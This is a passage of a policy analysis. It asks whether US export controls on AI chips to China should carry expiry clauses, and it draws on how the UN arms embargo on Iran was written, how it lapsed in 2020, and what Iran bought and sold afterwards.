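# Sunset Clauses for AI Chip Export Controls and the Precedent of the UN Arms Embargo on Iran

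## Arms embargoes, chip export controls and clauses that end them

An arms embargo bans the supply of weapons to a country or armed group. An export control bars companies from sending certain goods abroad without their government's permission. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep China from obtaining the best AI accelerators, the chips built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Those controls have expanded almost every year, and nobody has settled how they will end.

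The UN arms embargo on Iran is one of the few cases in which the drafters settled how the restriction would end. The Security Council restricted Iran's arms trade from 2007, tied the restriction to the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, and let it lapse in October 2020 under a clause written five years earlier. In September 2025 the earlier UN sanctions returned through "snapback", a procedure that restored them unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Whether a chip control could follow the same pattern depends largely on verified conduct, meaning behaviour by the restricted party that an agreed body has checked against an agreed standard. The Iran clause is worth copying if such conduct can replace an indefinite ban, but is mainly a warning if it cannot.

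### How a Security Council embargo binds states

The UN Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets it order measures short of force, including a halt to arms sales, once it has determined that a situation threatens international peace. Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry out such decisions. Article 103 gives that duty priority over other treaties, so a supplier cannot justify a delivery by citing a defence pact with the buyer.

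Each government has to write a UN arms embargo into its own law, refuse export licences and stop shipments. The Security Council usually appoints a committee to oversee the embargo and often a panel of experts to investigate breaches, but the Council has no customs service to enforce it.

A substantive decision of the UN Security Council needs nine votes in favour and no veto, which is a vote against by a permanent member. An abstention does not block a decision. If the Council imposes an embargo with no end date, only a new resolution can lift it, and a single permanent member can block that resolution indefinitely. Lawyers call this the reverse veto. If the embargo has an end date, the states that want to keep it must instead find nine votes and avoid a veto. The embargo on South Sudan, in force since July 2018, has an end date and continues only because the Council keeps renewing it. In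 May 2025 the renewal passed with nine votes in favour, the minimum, and six abstentions.

### How a US export licence works

The legal basis for American chip controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act gives the President authority over "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). This authority covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the regulations.

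An exporter begins by finding the item on BIS's Commerce Control List, where advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090. The exporter then checks whether the reasons for control listed in that entry require a licence for the destination. The exporter must also check who will use the item and for what, since some users and uses require a licence even when the item and destination do not. If the sale needs a licence, BIS reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy.

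Whether a chip can be exported then depends largely on how BIS reviews license applications. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS starts from the position that it will refuse the license, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some lawyers regard this as "effectively barring" exports. Under case-by-case review, BIS presumes neither approval nor denial. BIS can therefore open or close a market without changing the control list, as it did in January 2026, when it moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips bound for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. It can also make such changes quickly, because ECRA exempts these rules from the usual notice and public comment. BIS relied on that exemption for the H200 change, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026).

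The controls cover foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of US content, and many goods made abroad with US technology. Without this coverage, they would miss their main target, Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan.

An individual licence normally runs for four years, but neither the requirement to hold one nor ECRA has an expiry date. ECRA's predecessor, the Export Administration Act of 1979, did have one. It lapsed in August 2001, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the regulations in force for the next seventeen years. Chip controls could likewise outlast a sunset clause if a president kept them in force under other powers.

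### Measuring a chip

BIS needed a number that would separate an AI accelerator from an ordinary processor. It uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so engineers count it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers in the calculation. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from gaining or losing by its choice of format. If formats give different results, the controls use the highest one.

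One example is Nvidia's H200, released in 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* lists a newer Nvidia chip at 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 153% more than the H200, which implies about 988 trillion for the H200. Multiplying 988 by 16 gives roughly 15,800, close to the 15,840 published in *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. The H200 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the product stays the same.

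The main control threshold is a TPP of 4,800, with a lower threshold of 1,600 for chips that pack their performance into a small area. The H200 is far above both. TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of memory. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) identifies bandwidth as the usual bottleneck when a trained model answers queries. The January 2026 rule therefore capped both TPP and bandwidth.

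### Chip controls since October 2022

- **October 2022.** BIS imposed the first broad controls on advanced chips for China and on supercomputers there. Nvidia responded with versions that had slower chip-to-chip links and fell just outside the rule.
- **October 2023.** BIS closed that gap with an update, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which made TPP the main test.
- **December 2024.** BIS added controls on chipmaking equipment and on the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need.
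- **January 2025.** In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world with countries sorted into tiers. It also covered the weights of some AI models, the learned numbers that make a model work.
- **May 2025.** After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
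- **January 2026.** BIS opened the case-by-case route for the H200.
- **November 2026.** BIS extended the controls to remote access and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

Eighteen months passed between the announcement and the Diffusion Rule's repeal. During that time the rule remained in the regulations, but the agency declined to apply it. Some of its provisions had restated older BIS guidance, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a lack of clarity over whether those parts still applied. If the rule had included an expiry date, exporters would at least have known which day to plan for.

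### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent chips they could not import, using them over a network in another country's data centre. This is called remote access. BIS concluded in January 2009 that selling computing capacity in this way fell outside its regulations, and confirmed that view in 2014 (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Remote access became a large business. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway* (Morales, 2026) describes how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used a Singaporean subsidiary to rent from Nscale, a British data-centre company. That customer supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

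BIS filed an interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or from Country Group D:5, the list of states under a US arms embargo. China and Iran are both on the list, which has more than 20 countries according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). A company counts as coming from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance counts as Chinese.

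"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. That equals about 758 H200s, or about 333 of the newer B200s at the 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second that SemiAnalysis gives for that chip. ByteDance's 2,000 chips in Norway would come to around 72,000,000 TPP, six times the threshold. Linked data centres count as one, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several sites. An operator also needs a licence if it starts providing that much computing power to a customer after the chips arrive.

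BIS reviews these applications case by case, and it exempted commercial recommender systems like those that online shops and social media companies run. The exemption could matter a lot to ByteDance, because whether the same chips need a licence might depend on what the company runs on them.

A separate part of the rule concerns diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a user or place that its licence does not allow. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list.

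Data centres that already served companies from the embargoed countries above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable. The rule's "Dates" section gives an effective date and a deadline for public comments, but no end date.

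### Four ways a restriction can end

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone extends it, as in the UN arms embargo on South Sudan. The drafter also has to choose the default at expiry, which is what happens if nobody acts. The restriction can lapse, continue or return, and the choice determines who benefits from deadlock.

Conditional expiry ends a restriction when the restricted party's actions or other events meet a stated condition. In August 1998 the Security Council promised to suspend its sanctions on Libya, including the arms embargo, once the Secretary-General reported that two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing had arrived in the Netherlands for trial and that Libya had satisfied French investigators about a second bombing. He reported this on 5 April 1999, and the suspension took effect immediately. The Secretary-General was the certifier, the person or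 body that decides whether the condition has been met. His task was easier because the suspects' arrival could be publicly verified.

The arms restrictions on Iran were to end after five years, or sooner if the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, found that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities (its "Broader Conclusion"). Under such a clause, restrictions end by the set date even if the country behaves badly.

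US chip controls can end at the discretion of the government that imposed them. BIS adds to them, relaxes them or stops enforcing them when the administration decides to, and the reasons need not concern the restricted party's behaviour. In November 2026 President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have held back restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

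A clause that sets conditions for ending an embargo can also leave the decision to the President's discretion. Congress wrote the US arms embargo on China into law in 1990. The President may end it by reporting either that China has made progress on a list of political reforms or that ending it serves the national interest, so the embargo can end without the reforms. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton invoked the national interest to clear particular exports, notably satellites for launch in China, while the ban on arms sales stayed in place.

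### Where the two cases differ

The UN arms embargo on Iran bound every member state, including Russia and China, which were Iran's likeliest suppliers and both voted for it in 2007. The Security Council could not impose a similar embargo on China, because China would veto it. The US chip controls are largely unilateral, and they bind foreign companies only because those companies depend on American technology. China rejects that reach. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson who called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". That objection does not by itself rule out a bargain, since Iran called the UN resolutions against it illegal and negotiated over them anyway.

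China's own chip industry is a harder problem. Iran built missiles and drones but depended on imports for modern aircraft and tanks, whereas China already makes AI chips, though fewer and weaker ones than the United States. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress estimated that Nvidia's H200 had about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip, and that Chinese output that year was 1–4% of American production. It also noted that Huawei didn't plan to match the H200 before late 2027. As that gap narrows, permission to buy American chips becomes a smaller reward for good conduct. Chinese regulators have already barred imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with US rules. The institute still expected Chinese companies to want the H200, because no Chinese chip matched it.

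Another difference is that chips can be used remotely. Companies in Beijing and Oslo can use the same chip in Norway on the same day, whereas a tank serves the army that holds it. Monitoring ports and borders can go a long way toward enforcing an embargo on tanks, but chip controls also have to track who uses the chips.

The embargo on Iran was also part of a bargain in which Iran accepted specific limits on its nuclear programme, and international inspectors were in the country to check them. The chip controls place no comparable requirements on the Chinese government, because their conditions apply to exporters, data centres and buyers. Trump and Xi Jinping left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day the remote-access rule took effect (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*,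 2026).

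## How the Iran embargo was written, how it lapsed and what Iran did

The UN ban on selling weapons to Iran began more than three years later than most summaries suggest. They describe the arms embargo as one ban on both buying and selling, in force from 2007 until 2020. *1747 (2007)* (2018), the UN's own summary of its first resolution on the subject, describes a "two-way arms embargo". At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in July 2015, a speaker said the embargo had been hurting for nearly a decade.

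### A ban on exports in 2007, a ban on sales in 2010

Resolution 1747, which the Security Council adopted unanimously in March 2007, forbade Iran to export any arms and obliged all other states to stop their nationals from buying them. Its paragraph on sales to Iran, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Iran, Adds Arms Embargo* (2007), was much weaker. It only called on governments to "exercise vigilance and restraint" over seven kinds of weapon: tanks, armoured vehicles, heavy artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships and missiles. In Security Council drafting, "calls upon", unlike "decides", generally creates no legal duty. Russia objected even to this mild wording, according to an analysis on Security Council Report's website.

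In June 2010, Resolution 1929 imposed a binding ban on sales, ordering all states to prevent the supply of those seven kinds of weapon and their spare parts. Twelve Security Council members voted in favour, Brazil and Turkey voted against, and Lebanon abstained (United Nations, 2010). The Arms Control Association (2010), a Washington research group, pointed out that this was the first time Russia and China had voted to cut Iran off from major weapons.

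The 2010 ban still left out most surface-to-air missiles, because the Council took its seven categories from the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary reporting scheme that doesn't cover them. Iran could therefore buy a long-range air-defence system, and it later bought one.

Neither resolution had an end date. Under Resolution 1747, the Council would suspend the sanctions for as long as Iran suspended all uranium enrichment and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verified the halt. It would terminate them once it determined that Iran had fully complied with the Council's resolutions and met the requirements of the IAEA's board. Because termination required a Council decision, any permanent member could block it, which is known as a reverse veto.

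Iran never passed that test. Its foreign minister told the Council in 2007 that pressure would not change Iranian policy, and Iran went on building centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It had about 19,000 before the nuclear deal, according to Secretary of State John Kerry in CNN's *Secretary of State John Kerry* (2015). The first version of the embargo was thus a pure conduct clause, and in almost nine years under it, Iran did not change its conduct as required. The Council may have demanded too much, since Iran treated enrichment as a right and the 2015 deal let it keep enriching on a smaller scale.

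### The terms of Annex B

The UN Security Council endorsed the nuclear deal in *Resolution 2231* on 20 July 2015, six days after negotiators finished it. The resolution reproduces the deal as Annex A. The arms terms are in Annex B, a statement by the six powers and the European Union that the resolution made binding on all states. Iran was not a party to that statement, and a footnote in the deal specifies that the resolution's provisions are not provisions of the deal. An Iranian shipment of rifles to Yemen would therefore have broken the resolution but not the deal, and snapback was available only for breaches of the deal.

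Under paragraph 5 of Annex B, states could supply Iran with the seven kinds of weapon, or related training, finance and maintenance, only if the Council "decides in advance on a case-by-case basis to approve". Paragraph 6(b) applied the same rule to arms of any kind coming out of Iran. This was formally a permit system, and Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said on the day of the deal that deliveries would be possible with the Council's approval (The Moscow Times, 2015). But each sale needed nine votes and no American veto, and by August 2020 the Council had approved none, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.N. Ban on Iran Arms Transfers* (2020).

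The same resolution used the opposite default for nuclear equipment. The Joint Commission, made up of the deal's participants, reviewed each proposed sale, and its recommendation took effect unless the Council voted to reject it within five working days. So the drafters knew how to let a sale proceed without a Council vote, but they required the Council's approval for weapons sales until that restriction expired.

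Both arms paragraphs were set to expire five years after "Adoption Day", or when the IAEA reported its Broader Conclusion, if that came sooner. Inspectors usually need years to reach that conclusion, so the paragraphs were always more likely to expire on the fixed date. However badly Iran behaved, they would lapse by October 2020 unless there was a snapback or a new Council resolution.

Adoption Day was 18 October 2015, 90 days after the Council's endorsement. The older resolutions stayed in force until the IAEA verified that Iran had carried out a first set of nuclear cutbacks. It did so on 16 January 2016 (Permanent Mission of Iran to the UN in Vienna, *5 Years after the JCPoA Adoption Day And Termination of Certain Restrictions*, 2020). The new terms applied only from then, so the "five-year" restriction ran for four years and nine months.

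Resolutions 1747 and 1929 would have remained in force past October 2020 if Iran had not made the cutbacks that inspectors verified in January 2016. After that month, however, no finding by the inspectors could by itself delay the end of the arms embargo.

| Date | Milestone | What changed or was due to change |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2015 | Adoption Day | The five-, eight- and ten-year clocks started |
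| 16 January 2016 | Implementation Day | Annex B replaced the earlier UN resolutions |
| 18 October 2020 | Five years | End of the arms restrictions and of a travel ban on 23 Iranians |
| 18 October 2023 | Eight years | End of the missile-technology restrictions and asset freezes |
| 18 October 2025 | Ten years | End of Resolution 2231 itself, unless snapback came first |
| About 2031 | Fifteen years | End of the caps on enriched uranium |

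The IAEA's Broader Conclusion could bring forward the five-year and eight-year dates but not the end of the resolution itself. The arms restrictions were the first to expire, roughly a decade before the end of Iran's 300 kg limit on uranium enriched to 3.67%. Iran was therefore to receive this benefit long before it had met all its obligations.

Under Annex B, any participant in the deal could ask the Joint Commission to review the annex's dates at a ministerial meeting. The commission could then, by consensus, make a recommendation to the Council. Iran sat on the commission, so it could block an extension there. The Council could still pass a new resolution, but Russia or China could veto it.

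The resolution also provides, in paragraph 27, that the deal's terms should not be considered "as setting precedents for any other State". This prevents a government from citing the deal as a legal precedent, but anyone can still copy a clause that worked or learn from one that failed.

### How the negotiators got to five years

In April 2015 the negotiators published a framework for the deal that left it unclear whether the arms embargo would continue. The United States promised "the comprehensive lifting of all U.N. Security Council sanctions" in a statement, but also said that important restrictions on conventional arms would continue, according to PBS. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, said in a television interview that month that arms embargoes would "stay in place".

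Iran disagreed and, on 6 July, a day before the deadline, demanded with Russia's backing that any deal also end the embargo, PBS reported. China took the same side. Russia and China both saw Iran as a lucrative market, according to a New York Times account in Business Standard, *Clearing hurdles to Iran nuclear deal with standoffs, shouts and compromise* (2015).

Iran could argue that the arms restrictions should end once there was a nuclear settlement, because the Council had imposed them to obtain one and had promised in 2007 to lift them once Iran complied. Kerry accepted much of this argument. The Washington Examiner's *Kerry: Extension of Iran arms embargo a 'victory'* reports that he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Iran had "a very legitimate argument" and that any extension was a victory, since three of the seven countries at the table wanted the embargo to end at once.

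The parties still had to agree on how long the embargo would last. *P5+1 Negotiations with Iran*, by the law firm Paul Hastings, cites a report from the Russian news agency TASS that they were discussing terms of between two and eight years. They had also considered suspending the embargo early and lifting it fully later. They settled on five years for conventional arms and eight for missile technology. Five years is the midpoint of the reported range. These accounts do not connect the five-year term to how long Iran would need to earn trust or how long its neighbours would need to prepare.

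Kerry warned his team that any end date for the arms embargo would inflame Congress. Shortly before midnight on 13 July he called President Obama, and the two agreed that the nuclear limits mattered more than the risk of Iran someday buying conventional weapons, so they could trade away the embargo to secure those limits.

Congress objected on the day of the deal. The opening statement at a House Foreign Affairs Committee (2015) hearing quoted the country's top military officer, who had advised that the United States should "under no circumstances" relieve the pressure on Iran over the arms embargo. Kerry replied on CNN a few days later that the UN sanctions had always been expected to end. He was right about the 2007 text, which provided for ending them once Iran had complied. But it did not provide for ending them on a fixed date whether or not Iran was complying, which was what the critics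 feared.

### The American withdrawal and Iran's breaches

For the first two years, Iran kept within the nuclear limits. A UN report on 2017, which Iran Watch republished, recorded no more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges installed at Iran's main enrichment plant in Natanz, no uranium enriched above 3.67%, and no enrichment at the underground Fordow site.

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States would leave the nuclear deal, and he restored American sanctions over the following months. The Congressional Research Service lists the coming end of the arms ban among the administration's reasons for leaving. That expiry date had helped to bring Russia, China and Iran to an agreement in Vienna three years earlier.

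Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in steps. In July 2019 it passed the cap on its uranium stockpile and then the 3.67% limit on enrichment. It expanded work on advanced centrifuges in September, resumed enrichment at Fordow in November, and announced in January 2020 that it would no longer observe the limit on centrifuge numbers. The Iran Primer, a reference site of the United States Institute of Peace, describes these as calibrated moves to press Europe for the economic benefits the deal had promised. The Arms Control Association judged each move quickly reversible.

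The breaches were still large. In late August 2020 the IAEA put Iran's stockpile at about 2,105 kg of enriched uranium. The deal capped the stockpile at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kg of uranium, so Iran held roughly ten times its limit.

Iran was also breaking the arms restrictions. US and allied forces intercepted Iranian weapons bound for the Houthi movement in Yemen in November 2019 and February 2020, and in June 2020 the UN Secretary-General reported to the Council on Iran's attempts to send the weapons. Iran denied such transfers. In the summer of 2020 the Council therefore had reports of two kinds of misconduct, one of which involved the arms trade that paragraph 6(b) restricted.

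### The vote of 14 August 2020

The United States wanted the Council to extend the arms restrictions before October. At home, 387 members of the House of Representatives had signed a letter in favour, and the Gulf monarchies and Israel also supported an extension. In June, in remarks quoted by the International Crisis Group, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the aim was not another short extension, because "that's how we got into this mess". He said the embargo should stay until the world could be assured that Iran would not use the weapons, or the money from selling them, for malign purposes.

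Pompeo was asking for a conduct test like that of 2007, but with a vaguer standard and no inspectorate to apply it. The final American draft contained no standard and provided that the expiring paragraphs "shall continue to apply until the Security Council decides otherwise". The United States could then have kept the embargo in place by vetoing any resolution to end it, even if Iran's conduct had become exemplary.

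The Council voted in writing because of the pandemic. *Letter dated 15 August 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (Djani, 2020) records two votes in favour (the United States and the Dominican Republic), two against (Russia and China) and eleven abstentions. The draft needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if Russia and China had not voted against it.

Several of the abstaining governments agreed with the United States about Iran's behaviour. Estonia's envoy wrote that "Iran's actions do not support" the planned lifting of the embargo, and then abstained. Britain, France and Germany cited repeated Iranian arms transfers to Yemen, Lebanon, Syria and Iraq, and warned that expiry could harm regional security. They abstained mainly because the draft had no chance of passing and they wanted to save what was left of the nuclear deal. Belgium thought the draft could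 endanger that effort, and Iran's president had threatened a "crushing" response to any extension, as the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Rejects Iran Arms Embargo Extension* noted.

Russia argued that an extension would be unlawful as well as unwise. It said that the restrictions were to last exactly five years, that nobody had ever meant to extend them, and that only a consensus in the Joint Commission could legitimately change the date. The last claim goes beyond the text. Under Annex B the commission "may" review the dates, but nothing in the annex removes the Council's power to adopt a new resolution. Russia had a better basis for saying that the United States had given up its own seat on the commission by leaving the deal.

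A shorter extension would probably have won more votes but still been vetoed. Germany said it had discussed "a number of possible ways forward" with other members and wanted more time. But Iran insisted that the timetable was an inseparable part of the bargain, and Russia and China supported it.

### The lapse

The restrictions ended on 18 October 2020 without a vote, report or other act by the Council. In a statement that The Iran Primer (2020) reproduced, Iran's foreign ministry called the termination "definitive and unconditional" and described the automatic expiry as an innovation of the deal. It added that the negotiators had foreseen that another party might break its obligations. In other words, Iran valued a fixed end date because no other government could stop the restrictions from expiring.

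The United States maintained that nothing had lapsed because it had already restored all the earlier UN sanctions through snapback in September. Nearly all the other Council members rejected that claim, and the United States dropped it in 2021. The UN treated the expiry dates as valid and later took its list of sanctioned people and companies off the Council's website, explaining that the five-year and eight-year terms had run out.

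The embargo ended in October 2020 because its fixed term ran out, so it is not an example of a restriction lifted for good behaviour. At the time, the IAEA was recording Iran at about ten times its uranium limit, and the Secretary-General was reporting illicit arms shipments. Iran's conduct had mattered in January 2016, when verified cutbacks brought the time-limited terms into force. It could have mattered again if a remaining participant in the deal had used snapback before the embargo expired. Britain, France and Germany could have done so but chose not to, for fear of losing the deal.

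### Who broke the bargain

US officials argued that Iran never changed its behavior. Kelly Craft, the US ambassador to the UN, told the Council that Iran remained in "significant non-performance" of its commitments under a flawed deal. Brian Hook, the State Department's envoy for Iran, argued that Iran had used the money from sanctions relief to finance an expansionist foreign policy. He said this violated the deal's preamble, which by his account committed Iran to a more peaceful Middle East.

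Iran, Russia and China trace the dispute to May 2018. By their account, the United States withdrew from the deal while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying, restored its sanctions and then punished other countries for trade with Iran that the deal had promised. Paragraph 26 of the deal records Iran's warning that it would treat renewed sanctions as "grounds to cease performing its commitments". On this view, Iran's enrichment in 2019 was the response it had warned of.

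The Europeans blamed both sides. In its statement after the vote, Germany attributed the deal's decline to the American withdrawal and to Iran's "systematic non-compliance" since July 2019.

On the nuclear limits, the order of events favours Iran, whose breaches began fourteen months after the American withdrawal. Hook's appeal to the preamble is weak, because the parties wrote only that they "anticipate" a contribution to peace, which is an expectation, not an obligation. But paragraph 26 only records what Iran had stated it would do, and the other parties did not grant it as a right. Nor does the American withdrawal excuse Iran's weapons exports. The export restrictions bound Iran whether or not anyone else kept the nuclear deal, and according to Hook, foreign navies were seizing Iranian shipments off Yemen in 2013 and off Oman in 2016, before the withdrawal.

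The Council did not have to rule on any of this, because the arms clause expired on the same day whichever account was true. If expiry had depended on conduct, fifteen governments would have had to agree on which account was true before they could know whether the embargo was still in force.

### What Iran bought

SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, keeps the standard database of arms transfers, which counts deliveries of major weapons. It includes air-defence batteries but misses most smuggled rifles and rockets, so it is a better guide to Iran's purchases than to its covert sales.

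Iran was importing few weapons well before 2010. Its UN ambassador, Majid Takht Ravanchi, cited SIPRI's finding that Iran imported relatively little by regional standards between 1994 and 2018. He said its imports had fallen significantly over that period and that it ranked 57th in the world from 2009 to 2019. Saudi Arabia ranked first from 2015 to 2019, with over 12% of all arms traded. Takht Ravanchi had an interest in making Iran look lightly armed, but US intelligence gave a similar account of its imports. The Defense Intelligence Agency reported in 2019 that Iran wanted modern equipment "it has largely been unable to acquire for decades", and the US government judged the ban on sales effective.

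The word "decades" is a reason for caution about that last judgement, because the binding UN ban was nine years old at the time and began when Iran already had a shortage. The United States had embargoed Iran since 1979 and had pressed other governments to do the same from 1983, and a 1992 law threatened penalties for foreign companies that sold Iran advanced weapons.

Iran's largest arms purchase under the time-limited restrictions was a weapon that they did not cover, so it needed no approval from the Council. Russia agreed in 2007 to sell Iran the S-300, a long-range air-defence system. In 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev banned the delivery by a decree that cited Resolution 1929. President Vladimir Putin lifted the decree in April 2015, while the resolution was still in force and unchanged. The two countries signed a new contract for four systems that November, and deliveries began in April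 2016, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank. A State Department spokesperson conceded in May 2016 that the sale was "not formally a violation", because the S-300 was only for defence.

Before the lapse, the Defense Intelligence Agency expected Iran to try to buy Russian Su-30 fighters, Yak-130 trainer jets and T-90 tanks. Pompeo also warned about China's J-10 fighter. In the sixteen months between the lapse and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, no supplier publicly confirmed delivering any of these. Yak-130s reached Iran in September 2023. Two months later, Iran's deputy defence minister, Mehdi Farahi, told the Iranian news agency Tasnim that plans were complete for Su-35 fighters and Mi-28 attack helicopters to join the armed forces. When the UN restrictions returned in September 2025, neither Iran nor Russia had publicly confirmed that any Su-35s had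 arrived.

### What Iran sold

The ban on Iranian arms exports had failed long before it lapsed. The Defense Intelligence Agency found that Iran was "often able to get high-priority arms transfers to its customers", including groups that the United States lists as terrorist organisations. Hook listed some of the cargoes that navies had intercepted: 400,000 rounds of ammunition in the Red Sea in 2014, and 1,500 Kalashnikov rifles and 200 rocket-propelled grenades in the Gulf of Oman in 2016. Successful deliveries leave less evidence than intercepted ones. Hook admitted that the embargo had not stopped the smuggling, but he argued for keeping it because without it "what Iran has been doing in the dark, it will do in broad daylight".

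That forecast proved more accurate than the one about fighter jets. In May 2022 Iran's most senior general opened a factory for Iranian-designed drones in Tajikistan, with the press present. By that autumn Russia was firing Iranian Shahed drones at Ukrainian cities. Iran at first denied supplying them, but in November 2022 its foreign minister acknowledged that it had sent Russia a small number of drones and said it had done so before the war.

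The United States, Britain and France accused both countries of violating Resolution 2231. Paragraph 6(b), which covered all weapons leaving Iran, had lapsed, so they relied on paragraph 4, the missile-technology restriction that ran until October 2023. Paragraph 4 required the Council's approval to transfer "all items" on a technical list to or from Iran, and any other items that a state determined could contribute to nuclear delivery systems. The list comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of exporting states, and includes complete drones with a range of at least 300 km. Most estimates put the Shahed-136's range well over 1,000 km.

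Russia and Iran replied that paragraph 4 covered only equipment for delivering nuclear weapons, and that these drones were not such equipment. The wording supports the Western reading, because the phrase about nuclear delivery qualifies only the unlisted items, so "all items" on the list are covered whatever their purpose. But the surrounding paragraphs are about nuclear-capable missiles, so the other reading was at least arguable. Russia could block any ruling by the Council, and the dispute was still unresolved when paragraph 4 expired on 18 October 2023. In September 2024 the American and European governments accused Iran of sending Russia short-range ballistic missiles, which Iran denied. By then no UN restriction applied to such a sale.

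### How much of this the lapse caused

The lapse alone seems to have had little effect on Iran's arms imports. Sellers still risked American sanctions, which Pompeo threatened on the day of the expiry to use against anyone who sold Iran conventional arms. The European Union kept its own embargo, which had covered all types of weapon since 2007, according to *Islamic Republic of Iran* by the Belgian research group GRIP. That left Russia and China as the plausible suppliers of advanced weapons. Iran was also short of money. American sanctions had cut its oil exports from more than two million barrels a day in early 2018 to a few hundred thousand by 2020, and fighters such as the Su-35 are expensive. Iran's foreign ministry said on the day of the lapse that a "buying spree" had no place in its defence doctrine. It may have said so because Iran had little choice, but Iran did rely heavily on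 weapons of its own design.

After invading Ukraine, Russia needed drones, which Iran made cheaply and in large numbers, and Iran could ask for aircraft in return. The trainer aircraft arrived nineteen months after the invasion and nearly three years after the embargo lapsed, which suggests that the war contributed more to their delivery than the lapse did. But the war also made it harder for Iran to get new fighters, because Russia needed them for its own air force.

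The lapse had a clearer effect on exports, though a legal one. Under paragraph 6(b), any shipment of drones to Russia without the Council's approval would have been a plain violation, whatever their range or purpose. After October 2020, Western governments had to argue that the drones were covered by a technical list, and after October 2023 they had no UN restriction to invoke. Keeping the embargo in force probably would not have stopped the sales. In 2023 Russia began importing artillery shells and missiles from North Korea, despite a UN arms embargo on that country that Russia had voted for in 2006 and that has no end date.

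## Whether a chip control should expire at all

The Iran embargo lapsed on schedule despite Iran's breaches, so before choosing an expiry date, anyone drafting a chip control has to decide whether it should expire at all. Americans who work on chip policy give four answers. The right answer depends on whether the control loses value over time, whether China wants relief enough to make concessions for it, and whether either government can trust the other to keep a bargain.

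### Four answers

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser when the first broad chip controls came out, argues for restricting chips indefinitely. In September 2022 he said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". In 2025 he told The Wire China, a news magazine, that strong controls on chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". No Chinese promise could end a control meant to keep the largest possible lead, because a larger lead would always be better. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, told a House committee in January 2026 that AI would determine whether the United States and its allies or "an axis of totalitarian regimes" led in virtually all technologies. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH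 Act* (2026) quotes him in support of a bipartisan Senate bill that would write into law the ban on selling China the most capable chips.

Others would restrict exports for a fixed period and then review the controls. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that officials set the limits using the information they had, which kept changing and forced constant updates. That supports scheduled reviews, though not necessarily letting the controls lapse. In December 2025, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed a bill to bar sales of the best chips to China for 30 months. Ricketts later co-sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, so supporting a fixed term doesn't necessarily mean wanting to relax the controls.

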